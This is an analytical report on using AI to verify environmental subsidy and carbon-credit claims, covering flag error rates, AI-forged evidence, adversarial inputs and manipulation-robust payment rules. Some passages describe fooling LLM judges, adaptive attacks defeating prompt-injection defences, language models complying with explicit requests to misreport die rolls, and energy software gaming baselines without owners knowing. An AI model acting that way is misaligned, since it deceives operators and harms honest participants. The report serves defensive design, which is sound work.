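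Agencies can prevent violations as well as punish them if they warn farmers early. If a field is still unmown in July, the agency can remind the farmer while there is time to mow it. Estonia's agency, which uses machine learning to check mowing, told the auditors that farmers know it monitors every field and that this deters cheating. That is plausible, but it is the agency's opinion and not a measured effect.

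### Asking farmers for a photograph

When the satellite result is doubtful, Ireland's agriculture department can send an inspector or ask the farmer for a photograph taken with an app that records the location. The department sorts fields into green, yellow and red. It can pay for green and yellow fields, while a red result may lead to a notice.

In June 2025 the department sent 1,538 notices about fields that seemed to contain an artificial surface, such as concrete. Farmers rejected 258 of these findings, or about one in six, and supported 179 of the rejections with photographs, according to Agriland's *Over 5,500 AMS notifications sent to farmers this year* (2025). A year earlier, 140 of 983 farmers rejected such a finding, according to Agriland's *DAFM* (2024). A farmer may dispute a correct finding, or accept a wrong one to avoid the trouble, so these shares are not error rates.

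An AI verifier can do some of the checks on such photographs. It checks that the recorded location is inside the field and that the date is recent enough. A classifier trained on labelled pictures then estimates how likely the photograph is to show grass rather than concrete, and passes unclear pictures to staff. A genuine photograph of the right field can still leave out the concrete, so the agency should specify where the farmer must stand and which way to point the camera. The location comes from the farmer's phone, which needs the same protection as any other device that a participant controls.

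### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose participants file 10,000 claims, of which 2% are false. An AI verifier catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

| | False claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged claims, or 27%, are false. The system wrongly flags a small share of honest claims, but honest claims outnumber false ones 49 to 1.

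If the operator refused every flagged claim automatically, it would refuse 490 honest participants to stop 180 dishonest ones. A right of appeal helps only those who use it, and in Ireland 19% of the June 2025 notices got no reply by the deadline. If the same share of the 490 failed to respond, 93 honest people would lose their money. The appeal also has to bring in new evidence, such as a visit or a photograph, because running the same software on the same image would produce the same result.

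The same system works well for choosing whom to inspect. Inspectors could find 180 false claims by visiting the 670 flagged participants, compared with about 13 if they visited 670 participants at random. The system is also good enough to approve small claims automatically, since only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged claims, about 0.2%, are false. The operator should still check some unflagged claims at random, or it won't know when participants have found a way to avoid flags.

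Before refusing claims automatically, an operator might want at least 90% of flags to be right. At the same catch rate, the system could then wrongly flag at most one honest claim in 490. That limit would be difficult to meet when checking satellite images, which clouds can spoil, and easier when checking for duplicate serial numbers.

Flags also become less reliable as false claims become rarer. If deterrence works and the share of false claims falls to 0.5%, the system catches 45 of them and wrongly flags about 498 honest ones, so only 8% of flags are correct. Operators usually don't know what share of claims are false. EU countries reported fraud amounting to 0.09% of farm payments in 2016–2020, but the European Court of Auditors warned that such figures reflect how much work countries put into finding fraud.

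A single figure for accuracy can hide all this. The system in the example judges 94.9% of claims correctly, while a system that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time. *AI Brings Disruptive Changes to Environmental Monitoring in China, Ministry Official Says* (Ma, 2026) reports an official's figure of over 70% for the accuracy of AI in detecting vehicle-inspection fraud and illegal truck emissions. That is impressive if it is the share of flags that are correct, but poor if it is the share of all vehicles classified correctly. *A Review of OBD-II-Based Machine Learning Applications* cites an accuracy of 94% for a system meant to find trucks with faulty or tampered exhaust treatment, but the researchers tested it on only four vehicles.

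An average error rate can also hide that errors fall mostly on one group. Suppose smallholders file 1,800 of the 9,800 honest claims, and the system wrongly flags 15% of theirs but only 2.75% of everyone else's. Smallholders would receive 270 wrong flags and everyone else 220, for the same total of 490. Smallholders would therefore receive 55% of the wrong flags, although they file only 18% of the honest claims.

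In carbon markets, an operator that buys AI checking to save money could easily be tempted to drop the site visits that make its flags useful. Respondents to a survey by ICVCM were much more likely to name lower costs as a benefit (70%) than earlier detection of fraud. They also had concerns about the tools: 39% worried about biased models, particularly ones trained on data from rich countries and then used elsewhere, and 38% worried about systems that outsiders can't inspect. Respondents wanted independent tests of different suppliers' tools on the same reference data, and they strongly supported combining digital tools with samples from the ground. *Building Integrity into Digital MRV* (2026) describes ICVCM's plan to take up these questions in a working group with the World Bank from March 2026.

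### True readings and unobserved baselines

A system that never misjudged a reading would still have approved many of the gamed payments, as with the farmed rats of Hanoi, because the rewarded activity took place. The HFC-23 plants did burn the gas, the bikes at Broadway did move, and Linde did use the electricity.

An inspector can't test a baseline by taking another measurement. A model can estimate a factory's baseline from similar factories, and a randomly chosen comparison group can show whether such estimates are right on average. But neither can establish the correct baseline for a particular factory, so a model can't be trained on known correct answers to judge individual baselines.

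A model that learns what is normal from data the participant controls can even help the participant cheat. If software had learned the Rumford mill's normal electricity use from its five baseline days, it would have treated the inflated level as ordinary and the return to normal as a real reduction. With a year of earlier readings, it could easily have flagged the change. An operator should therefore train such a model on data from before participants knew about the scheme.

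Supporters of AI checking could reply that software can look for gaming directly, by finding plants whose output follows the credit limit. It would compare how close each plant stays to the limit with earlier years and with plants outside the scheme. It would also look for changes on dates that matter only to the scheme, such as the first day of a crediting year.

AI checking would probably work as an alarm, because each month software could repeat the comparison that campaigners made for the HFC-23 plants. It could also find factories that use more electricity whenever an operator is calculating their baseline, or round trips between bike stations.

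An alarm for output near a limit works less well as a reason to refuse payment. Output near a limit can be a sign that the scheme is working, as it was at Changshu 3F, where output fell to the cap from above. If every plant in an industry responds to the reward in the same way, there may be no honest plants left for comparison. A plant that knows about the alarm can also vary its output while averaging 5% below the limit. That costs it about 5% of its credits, which raises the manipulation cost only slightly.

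Even a correct alarm doesn't entitle the operator to withhold money from a participant who has met the payment rule. The operator needs a term that forbids the conduct, like Lyft's ban on raising the points on offer, or a duty like the one Linde broke by ignoring MISO's instructions. Otherwise it has to pay the claim and change the rule for future claims.

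## Testing AI checkers against forged evidence and AI-assisted claims

Participants can also use AI to make false evidence, find inputs that a verifier wrongly accepts, and search the rules for gaps. An operator that tests its verifier only on old claims learns only how the verifier performs against people who weren't trying to fool it.

### The Khandwa dispute

In November 2025, the Khandwa district of Madhya Pradesh, India, won a national water conservation award worth 20 million rupees. Officials had recorded more than 129,000 works, such as farm ponds and pits that let rainwater sink into the ground. In late December, the newspaper Dainik Bhaskar reported that some of the district's pictures carried AI watermarks, according to ThePrint's *Madhya Pradesh IAS officers deny using AI-generated images*. Jitu Patwari, state president of the opposition Congress party, alleged that officials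 had used AI to make two-foot pits look like wells and had won the award with the images.

The district denied the allegations. In Deccan Herald's *MP*, Nagarjun Gowda, a senior district official, said the administration had found 21 AI-generated images on Catch the Rain, a portal that holds pictures for education and motivation. He said the award depended on another portal, where the district had uploaded photographs of 129,046 works. According to Gowda, the water ministry had checked all of those and inspected a random 1% of the works on site. The central government also called the allegations fake and said each entry had map coordinates, geotagged photographs and financial details, according to IANS's *PIB Fact Check dismisses claims of AI-generated images*.

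The district's reply is specific, but Gowda told ThePrint that ordinary people can't open the portal used for the award, so outsiders can't check it. The two portals were also easy to confuse. The ministry launched the award under its Catch the Rain campaign, according to a government factsheet from the Press Information Bureau.

Critics also had a complaint that doesn't depend on AI. The AIDEM's *National Water Award Under Cloud* (2025), an article hostile to the government, relays allegations that some ponds stood on cultivated land and that officials had counted decades-old structures as new. It noted on 30 December that no independent inquiry had settled the matter. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1323* records the dispute as an allegation, so counting every entry in the database as a proven fraud would overstate the total.

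The 1% inspection deserves more credit than critics gave it. It covered about 1,290 of the 129,046 works. If only one work in 200 were fake, the chance that a random sample of that size would miss every fake is 0.995¹²⁹⁰, or about 0.2%. A 1% check does little to deter thousands of participants who each file one claim, but it is enough to judge a single district that files all of them, provided inspectors choose the works themselves and can recognise an old pond presented as a new one. The ministry could largely settle the dispute by publishing which works its inspectors visited and what they found.

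### What forgers used before AI, and what AI adds

The clearer cases of AI-made evidence are small. In 2026 the city of Gurugram, near Delhi, dismissed an assistant sanitation inspector who had allegedly uploaded AI-generated photographs of an illegal dump as proof that it was clean, according to ThePrint's *Gurugram sanitation officer sacked for using AI images to ‘resolve’ issues*. DoorDash removed a driver over an AI-generated photograph submitted as proof of a delivery (Çelebi 2026, *DoorDash bans driver for using AI-generated delivery photo*). Lyft removed a driver over AI-generated pictures of a dirty back seat, used to justify a cleaning fee (IBTimes UK, *'Scammer' Lyft Driver Allegedly Tried to Charge Riders $75*).

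Customers exposed both drivers, one through a viral post and the other through a disputed charge. Environmental schemes often have no such customer. For example, a household that never received insulation may not know that somebody claimed for it.

That happened in France, where the MaPrimeRénov' scheme helps households pay for energy-saving renovations. In June 2026 a court sentenced seven people over applications that often used residents' personal data without their knowledge. Some applications used invented email accounts and signatures, and some of the energy audits relied on invalid certifications, according to The Connexion's *Seven sentenced over €1m energy grant fraud in France*. *MaPrimeRénov'* (Chekiri, 2026) describes the arrest of a man in August on suspicion of filing false papers for work that nobody did. *Fraude à MaPrimeRénov'* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that a court in Nanterre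 convicted ten men in a €4.84 million case in November. The known methods in the June and August cases would have worked before image generators existed.

The French housing agency used AI to look for fraud. The Connexion's *AI finds ‘soaring’ cases of fraud in French home renovation applications* says the agency discovered 44,000 fraudulent applications in 2024. Government figures published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, instead describe 44,000 *suspect* files that received extra checks, which prevented €229 million of fraud, or 7% of the grants committed. Proven fraud in grants already paid came to €8 million. The €229 million may include grants sought by some honest applicants who gave up when the agency asked for more documents, but the AI and the extra checks together probably stopped a good deal of fraud before the agency paid out.

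Installers claimed a British subsidy for electric-car chargers by sending generic images from the internet or using one image for several installations. An AI tool helped the department recover tens of thousands of pounds and saved a hundred years of manual checking, according to Highways News' *Net zero subsidy scheme for electric vehicle chargers triggers fraud increase*. Software can easily find duplicates, but an installer with an image generator could make a new picture for each claim, which a check for duplicates would miss.

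Cheaper forgery matters more when the reward is small. Suppose a convincing staged photograph costs £30 in time and materials, and a generated one costs 10p. For a £350 subsidy, generating the photograph raises the profit on a false claim from £320 to £349.90, which would hardly change anyone's mind. For a £5 reward, such as one for photographing a newly planted tree, it turns a £25 loss into a £4.90 profit. Cheap forgery therefore most affects schemes that pay many people small amounts, which are also the schemes least able to afford site visits. Generating images also lets one person file a thousand false claims in an afternoon.

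Documents are as easy to fake as photographs. *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (Robles, 2026) reports a US appeals board's finding about a government contractor, but the use of AI is unproven, as the "may" in the title indicates.

### Whether checkers can recognise generated images

People are poor at telling AI-generated images from real ones. *How Good Are Humans at Detecting AI-Generated Images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements by 12,500 players of an online quiz. The players were right 62% of the time, when guessing would have scored about 50%. They did worse with landscapes than with portraits, which is a problem for anyone checking photographs of fields and ponds. Microsoft's detection software got more than 95% right on the same kind of task.

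Detectors do worse on images unlike the ones they learned from. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested published detectors on fakes collected from social media. The image detectors scored 45% lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better. Image generators and detectors have both improved since the two studies, so neither study's figures apply to current products. The drop between test sets is the more lasting finding. An operator should test a detector on images that come from the newest generators, show the kinds of subjects photographed in its own scheme, and are compressed the way its app compresses them.

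A genuine photograph can also mislead. Someone can photograph a neighbour's heat pump, and an image detector will correctly classify the picture as not AI-generated.

### Inputs built to pass

An ordinary forgery only has to look right to a person. A participant who knows that software makes the decision can instead search for an input that the software misjudges, even if it would not fool a person.

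For over a decade, image classifiers have been vulnerable to changes too small to alter what a person sees. Researchers measure this weakness by counting how often a classifier still labels the altered pictures correctly. An ordinary classifier gets almost none right. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to resist such changes, and it got 74% right on a simple test with ten categories. It failed on about a quarter of the pictures, including the few it would have got wrong anyway. The attackers in this test could study the classifier's internal workings, which a participant in a subsidy scheme normally can't.

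Language models that grade documents can also be fooled. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave such models nearly empty answers and asked whether each one matched the correct solution. Some models accepted well over half of these answers on some tests. Retraining a model on examples of empty answers nearly eliminated the problem, but someone had to discover the weakness first.

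A participant doesn't need any of this research if the operator allows unlimited attempts. Suppose a verifier rejects 90% of forged photographs, and each new forgery has an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of n attempts passes is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If a forged photograph has a 10% chance of passing on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one passes is 65% after 10 attempts and 90% after 22. Making 22 images with an image generator costs almost nothing. The operator can limit resubmissions, send a second failure to a human, and avoid telling people exactly why a photograph failed. All three restrictions also make the process harder for honest people. A farmer with a cheap phone may need four attempts to get a clear picture, and a rejection without a reason does little to help them fix it.

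Secrecy also gives little protection if the operator has bought a standard product. A participant may be able to buy the same one, test forgeries at home and submit only those that pass, so the operator would never see the failed attempts.

### Lying to a machine and lying through one

Some people who would not lie to an official may lie on a form. *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, 2022) reports two experiments with 866 people. Participants flipped a coin in private, reported the results and earned money for favourable ones. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports should average 50% favourable, so the excess measures how much a group cheated. People who reported to a machine cheated about three times as much as those who reported to a person. Giving the machine human features made no difference. In the second experiment, participants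 could choose whether to report to a person or a machine, and dishonest ones tended to prefer the machine.

The sums were small and nobody risked a penalty, so the threefold difference won't carry over directly to a carbon project. It is most relevant to schemes that rely on self-reports, such as surveys of how often a family uses its new stove, because people have less to lie about when a scheme reads a meter. If a person made a five-minute phone call about each of 10,000 self-reported claims, the calls would take 833 hours. Calling a tenth of claimants would take less time, but it probably works only if they expect the call before they fill in the form.

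Some people have an AI system report false results for them, and they seem more willing to cheat when they don't have to state the lie. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants according to the number reported from a die roll. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". Among those who only set a goal for the machine, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12–16% chose full honesty.

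The language models also complied more often than human assistants when participants explicitly asked for outright cheating. Human assistants complied in roughly 25–40% of cases, depending on the task, and the models in roughly 60–95%. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't end it. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may refuse more often. However, a participant in an actual scheme can choose an assistant that doesn't refuse.

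An operator can apply the first result to its claim forms. If software prepares a claim, the form can require a named person to confirm each figure ("I drew 15 megawatts on Tuesday") instead of approving the whole claim with one click. This is inexpensive but slows filing, and people who confirm thirty figures in a row soon stop reading them.

 

These results suggest that home energy software could do a good deal of gaming that its owners never chose. Few households would bother to inflate an electricity baseline by hand, but software would do it. In the New York example, using a battery to shift a kilowatt-hour into the baseline hours earns about 6 cents and wastes 2, which comes to about $60 a summer at 10 kilowatt-hours a day over 147 ordinary days. An owner who told the software only to minimise the bill might never learn that the $60 came from inflating the baseline.

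### Searching the rules for gaps

Tax law is the closest field in which researchers have tested AI on this task. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading language models on checking known US tax-minimisation strategies, filling in missing steps and devising strategies from scratch. One model produced a strategy that the researchers considered entirely new. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) translated rules into a formal language, used planning software to search for sequences of legal steps that reduce the tax, and demonstrated the method on a case study.

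Most environmental payment rules are far shorter than a tax code, so they should be easier to search for loopholes. Models have also become much stronger since 2025. But people found the known loopholes in environmental schemes without AI. Factory managers found the HFC-23 incentives, and a few cyclists worked out station flipping with an app and a watch. AI mainly lets participants who couldn't have afforded a consultant search for loopholes too.

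The operator can run the same search before launch, with the advantage that closing a gap closes it for everyone. It can give a model the draft rules and ask for the cheapest way to earn €1,000 without reducing any harm. For a scheme like Citi Bike, it can also train a program to maximise points in a simulation. The simulated cyclist of 1998 learned to ride in circles for reward this way, with far weaker software.

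The advantage disappears if the operator can't change the rules quickly. Lyft could rewrite its algorithm whenever it chose, but critics said the new HFC-23 cap didn't apply to crediting periods already under way. If a rule is fixed for seven years, a participant who finds a gap in it can exploit it until that period ends, so long-running schemes need a clause that lets the operator correct errors for future claims. Honest investors will dislike that clause because it makes their income less certain.

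### Defences and what they cost

With *capture at source*, the operator's app takes the photograph, adds the time and place, and signs the record on the phone, and the participant can't upload a file. An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale would require time-stamped, geolocated photographs for some of the work that earns French energy-saving certificates, with a one-year trial to settle the details.

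India's experience suggests not relying on a photo app alone. Its rural employment programme made a photo attendance app mandatory in 2022. The rural ministry later listed at least seven ways people had misused the app, including unrelated photographs and pictures taken earlier, according to Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers*. The ministry ordered existing staff to check the photographs daily, so some of the automated work went back to people.

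Forged evidence is harder to prepare for a live video call. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, suggests that an insurer's employee direct the claimant to pan, zoom and show particular features. It also suggests that insurers request original files and photographs from several angles with an object for scale, and make more site visits. At ten minutes a call, 10,000 claims would take 1,667 hours of staff time. Debevoise warns insurers not to overcorrect by delaying or wrongly denying honest claims.

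*Unannounced site visits* work however good a forgery is, because inspectors can see for themselves whether a claimed pond exists. Visits to a random sample are also the best way to find out that a verifier has stopped working. Suppose an operator visits a random 200 of the participants whose claims passed. If 0.2% of the passed claims are false, inspectors will usually find no false claims. If participants learn a trick and the share rises to 5%, inspectors will find about ten. At an illustrative €100 a visit, this costs €20,000, or €2 a claim in a scheme with 10,000 claims. That is a negligible addition to the cost of a renovation grant, but too expensive for a €5 reward.

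Operators can compare records to decide which additional sites to visit. SAI India's *Data led Hybrid Audit on the execution of works* describes how Indian state auditors did this for works built under the same rural employment programme. They compared geotagged photographs with the programme's records and looked for warning signs, such as heavy spending on materials with hardly any days of labour. Then they inspected selected works. To pass this kind of check, someone who forges a photograph of a wall must also forge matching wage records, which is harder if other officials keep the payroll.

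*Having different models check one another* helps if they make different mistakes. If two models each miss 10% of forgeries, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, and 5% when the second model misses half of the forgeries that the first one misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A satellite image and an electricity bill will usually make a better pair than two language models reading the same document. A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of honest claims and a flag from either is enough, the share of honest claims flagged can reach nearly 10%, or about 956 of the 9,800 in the earlier example instead of 490.

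Paying people to try to cheat the scheme before launch shows how well its other defences work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences meant to stop language models from following harmful or hidden instructions. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Testing a checker on a fixed set of old forgeries can therefore be very misleading.

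The most useful figure from such an exercise is the cost of each false claim that gets through. Suppose testers spend £2,000 in time and tools and get 40 false claims accepted, for £50 each. A scheme that pays £350 a claim isn't ready, unless penalties make up the difference, but the same verifier may be good enough for a scheme that pays £20. The testers should include people who know the trade, such as heating installers, because they know which documents nobody reads. They need written permission and a separate budget, so that no false claim turns into a real payment. The bonus for reporting a weakness should exceed what a tester could earn by using it later. Real participants will have more time than the testers, so their cost per false claim will probably be lower than the measured one. The operator should repeat the exercise when new models appear.

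The table compares the four routes to an unearned payment when participants and operators both have current AI tools. The verdicts rest on judgement, because no published trial has compared the same scheme with and without AI on both sides.

| Route | Effect of AI on both sides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the harm | Neither, if the operator can change its rules quickly; easier if it can't | HFC-23 plants and Citi Bike riders found the gaps without AI. Tests on tax law suggest that both sides can search rules with it. |
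| Raise the baseline | Harder for large plants with years of earlier readings; easier for households with automated batteries | Rumford's earlier readings would have exposed its inflated baseline. The household effect is a calculation, supported by the experiments on delegation. |
| Falsify the reading | Harder where independent records exist; otherwise neither | Software led inspectors to one confirmed case among five suspicious Chinese factories. Nobody has measured how many it missed. |
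| Forge the evidence or win over the checker | Easier where a photograph or document is enough; neither where inspectors make unannounced visits | The Gurugram allegation, the drivers' fake photographs, and tests of detectors and AI judges. The known methods in the French grant frauds were older ones. |

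## Deciding how far an algorithm or AI system should set the payment

An operator that has checked a claim still has to decide how much to pay for it. It can leave that to software too, as Lyft does when an algorithm sets the points for each bike ride. One method is to train a model to predict the real reduction from the data a scheme records, then pay for the predicted amount. Even the most accurate model can become a poor payment rule, because it learns from data that people produced before they were paid for it, and people change the data once money depends on them.

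### A small model of a payment rule

Suppose a scheme issues b credits for each tonne of reduction in a participant's records, and each credit sells for p euros. The participant can overstate the reduction by m tonnes at a cost of (c/2)m² euros. Because of the square, each false tonne costs more than the one before. This is realistic where a few false tonnes can pass as rounding but a thousand need forged paperwork. The profit from overstating is:

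profit = pbm − (c/2)m²

The participant keeps adding false tonnes until the next one costs as much as it earns. The next tonne costs cm and earns pb, so:

m = pb ÷ c

false credits = b × m = pb² ÷ c

Halving b halves both the number of tonnes the participant invents and the credits issued for each one. With p = 10 and c = 0.5, the scheme issues 20 false credits at b = 1 and 5 at b = 0.5.

The flatter rule also weakens the reward for real reductions. Suppose cutting r real tonnes costs (k/2)r², with k = 0.1, so real cuts are cheaper than false ones. By the same reasoning, the participant cuts pb ÷ k tonnes.

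| | b = 1 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real reduction (tonnes) | 100 | 50 |
| Invented reduction (tonnes) | 20 | 10 |
| Credits issued | 120 | 30 |
| False credits | 20 | 5 |

The flatter rule creates a safety margin, because the scheme issues 30 credits for 50 real tonnes instead of 120 for 100, but it also loses 50 tonnes of real reductions. It doesn't make the participant any more honest, since a sixth of the credits are false in both columns. With these costs, b = 5/6 would give exactly one credit per real tonne, about 83 of each.

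The operator may control b, but the market sets p. If buyers realise that each credit now represents more than a tonne and pay €20 for it, the participant again earns €10 per recorded tonne and invents 20 tonnes. Real reductions would also recover to 100 tonnes, and the scheme would issue 60 credits for them.

The model also assumes that each additional false tonne costs more to fake than the last. This did not hold for the Cologne drinks dealer with the altered bottle machine, because each false return took the same few seconds. Halving the deposit would have halved his income from false returns, but once he had paid for the alteration, it would have given him no reason to stop sooner.

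### When the rule should follow measurements less closely

If every participant overstated by 20 tonnes, the operator could subtract 20 from every claim and keep b at 1. But some participants can cheat much more easily than others.

Heyen and Holtel (2026), in *Carbon Crediting When Better Measurement Is Not Enough*, model a crediting authority that commits to a rule while anticipating how developers will respond. They distinguish statistical accuracy from robustness to gaming, because a measurement can track real reductions closely when nobody interferes with it and still be easy to manipulate. Their best rule generally gives less than full weight to a project's own measurements. That weight should increase as measurements become more accurate or robust, and decrease as credit prices rise or developers differ more in their ability to game.

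An extension of the small model shows why price matters. Suppose half the projects can falsify, with c = 0.25, and the other half can't. Real reductions have a standard deviation of 30 tonnes across projects. The operator issues b credits per recorded tonne, plus or minus a fixed number that makes the average project's total correct. The table gives the typical error in a project's credits (the square root of the average squared error).

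| Credits per recorded tonne | Typical error at €10 a credit | Typical error at €20 a credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 18 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 |

At €10 the best value of b is about 0.7, and at €20 it is about 0.5. With b = 1, cheats get too many credits and honest projects too few. With b = 0, nobody gains by cheating, but every project gets the same number of credits whatever it achieved. A fixed number of credits can also attract projects that do nothing, so the operator needs some control over who joins. The table assumes that the payment rule doesn't affect real reductions, but a flat rule discourages effort, and accounting for that would raise the best value of b.

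Heyen and Holtel find that measurement error alone justifies a flatter payment rule, even if manipulation is too difficult to attempt. Suppose cookstove projects save two tonnes a stove on average, and one project's measured saving is three. If measurement errors are as large as the real differences between projects, the best estimate of that project's true saving is 2.5 tonnes a stove, because a high reading is probably partly luck.

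They illustrate their framework with project-level data on cookstove credits, a market that is moving towards meters. MECS's *Why metered carbon credits matter for clean cooking* reports that ICVCM approved three cookstove methods in 2025, two of them metered. Meters are more accurate than surveys, which is a reason to give a project's own figures more weight, but doing so also increases the reward for heating an empty stove to raise the reading.

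Heyen and Holtel use independent reassessments of cookstove projects to inform the model. A reassessment can show that a project received too many credits, but not whether the cause was manipulation or a bad assumption about firewood. The altered surveys that prosecutors allege at C-Quest could look much like an honest overestimate. To estimate c, an operator also needs to know how the figures change with the reward. The illustration shows what data a scheme would need, but it doesn't provide ready-made values for b.

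### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this kind of problem *strategic classification*, after a 2016 paper of that name by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters. The operator announces a rule, and participants then spend money or effort changing their data in response. The operator therefore chooses the rule that will work best after those changes.

Suppose a scheme pays for insulation in homes that score at least 50 on a test of heat loss. Owners can add up to 10 points by leaving windows open before the test, which costs them much less than the grant is worth. Every home with a true score of 40 or more can then qualify. An operator that expects this can raise the pass mark to 60, so that only homes with a true score of 50 or more can qualify. But an honest owner whose home scores 55 now gets nothing unless he opens the windows too.

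*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports that Hardt and colleagues showed that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Hardt and colleagues also gave an efficient method for certain kinds of manipulation cost. The theory assumes those costs are known, but an operator has to find them out.

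### Measuring manipulation costs in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight studied how people game algorithms in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to decide how much to lend. In one case they cite, a swindler spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day.

Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use. In some weeks everyone received a flat payment, which showed how people used their phones when they had no incentive to change. In other weeks, the app offered each person a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.

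We can estimate the cost of gaming from how much people respond to a reward. In the small model, a reward of pb per tonne produces m = pb ÷ c false tonnes, so c is the reward per unit divided by the change it causes. Each extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, though that figure is imprecise. Björkegren and colleagues put c, in cents, at about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. On those estimates, ten extra texts cost a person about 2 cents in money and trouble, and ten extra calls cost 24 cents. Incoming calls and texts were harder to increase than outgoing ones because someone else has to make or send them. People also differed in gaming ability, and those at the 90th percentile found gaming twice as easy as those at the 10th.

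The researchers then trained two kinds of payment rule, a standard one and one adjusted for how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner". For this target, the standard rule added 0.625 shillings for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 for each text sent. The adjusted rule kept most of the reward for calls, at 0.542 shillings, but cut the deduction for each text sent to 0.107 and added a deduction of 0.121 for each text sent or received in the evening.

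Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| On data from weeks without incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
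| In use, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The standard rule predicted better than the adjusted rule on the ungamed data, but it was the worse payment rule once people knew how it worked. Disclosing it raised its error by 23%. When the adjusted rule was disclosed instead, its error was 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule and 11% higher than that of the secret adjusted rule.

The comparison is a fair test because the researchers made real payments under both rules. But phone use predicted income only weakly, explaining about 3% of the variation, and the rewards were a few dollars a week. The difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant only in the pooled result, and for income alone it could easily be chance. Participants who made extra calls were also doing what the app invited them to do. A carbon developer with millions of euros at stake would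 try harder, and might falsify records as well as change its behaviour.

Few environmental schemes can afford months of randomised rewards before they start. A cheaper option is to ask people who know the trade, such as heating installers or former plant managers, what it would cost to shift each figure by 10%. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) compares measured costs with guesses from a survey. The correlation between them, given in the main paper, was only 0.30, but in simulations a rule based on the guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement when the target was income. It achieved none when the target was intelligence.

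Dropping every easily manipulated measure throws away information, and in the researchers' simulations it worked less well than giving those measures less weight. In Kenya, for example, the phone's average battery level was one of the best predictors and also one of the easiest to change.

### Publishing the rule or keeping it secret

Keeping the formula secret made gaming harder in the Kenyan experiment, at least for a week at a time. When people knew only what the app was trying to guess, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the opposite direction to the one the rule rewarded, compared with 26% when they saw the formula.

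A lender may be glad when borrowers guess wrong about the rule, since making more calls doesn't make anyone richer. But an environmental scheme pays people to change what they do. A household that doesn't know which hours count can't move its laundry to other hours, and a developer that can't predict its credits will struggle to borrow money for a project. Uncertainty about the rule can discourage risk-averse people from gaming it, but it also discourages their honest effort.

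People also discover secret rules, as the Kenyan lender found. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), recommends adjusting even a rule the operator intends to keep secret, because this limits the damage if people discover it. Operators may have to disclose their rules anyway, because European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them.

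A sensible compromise is to publish the formula but keep the inspection plan secret. Honest participants need the formula to know which reductions will earn a payment. Knowing which 200 homes the inspectors will visit helps hardly anyone except cheats.

### Retraining on gamed data

Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain them when the predictions get worse. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours, one of which predicted the right payment best but was also the easiest to change. The first rule gave that behaviour nearly all the weight. Its average squared error rose from 0.25 on the training data to about 4,200 once people changed their behaviour in response.

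The second rule, trained on the gamed data, gave the behaviour almost no weight because it no longer predicted much. People then had no reason to manipulate it, so it became a good predictor again and the third rule restored its weight. The rules were still alternating after 1,000 rounds. Each had an error below 2 on the latest data but above 1,000 in use. The adjusted rule had an error of about 7 in both cases.

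The researchers chose these numbers to make manipulation matter a great deal, and retraining can do much better than it does here. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, the retrained rule nearly matched the adjusted rule after about four rounds. Further retraining made it slightly worse for income and substantially worse for intelligence, where it ended up less accurate than a rule that was never retrained.

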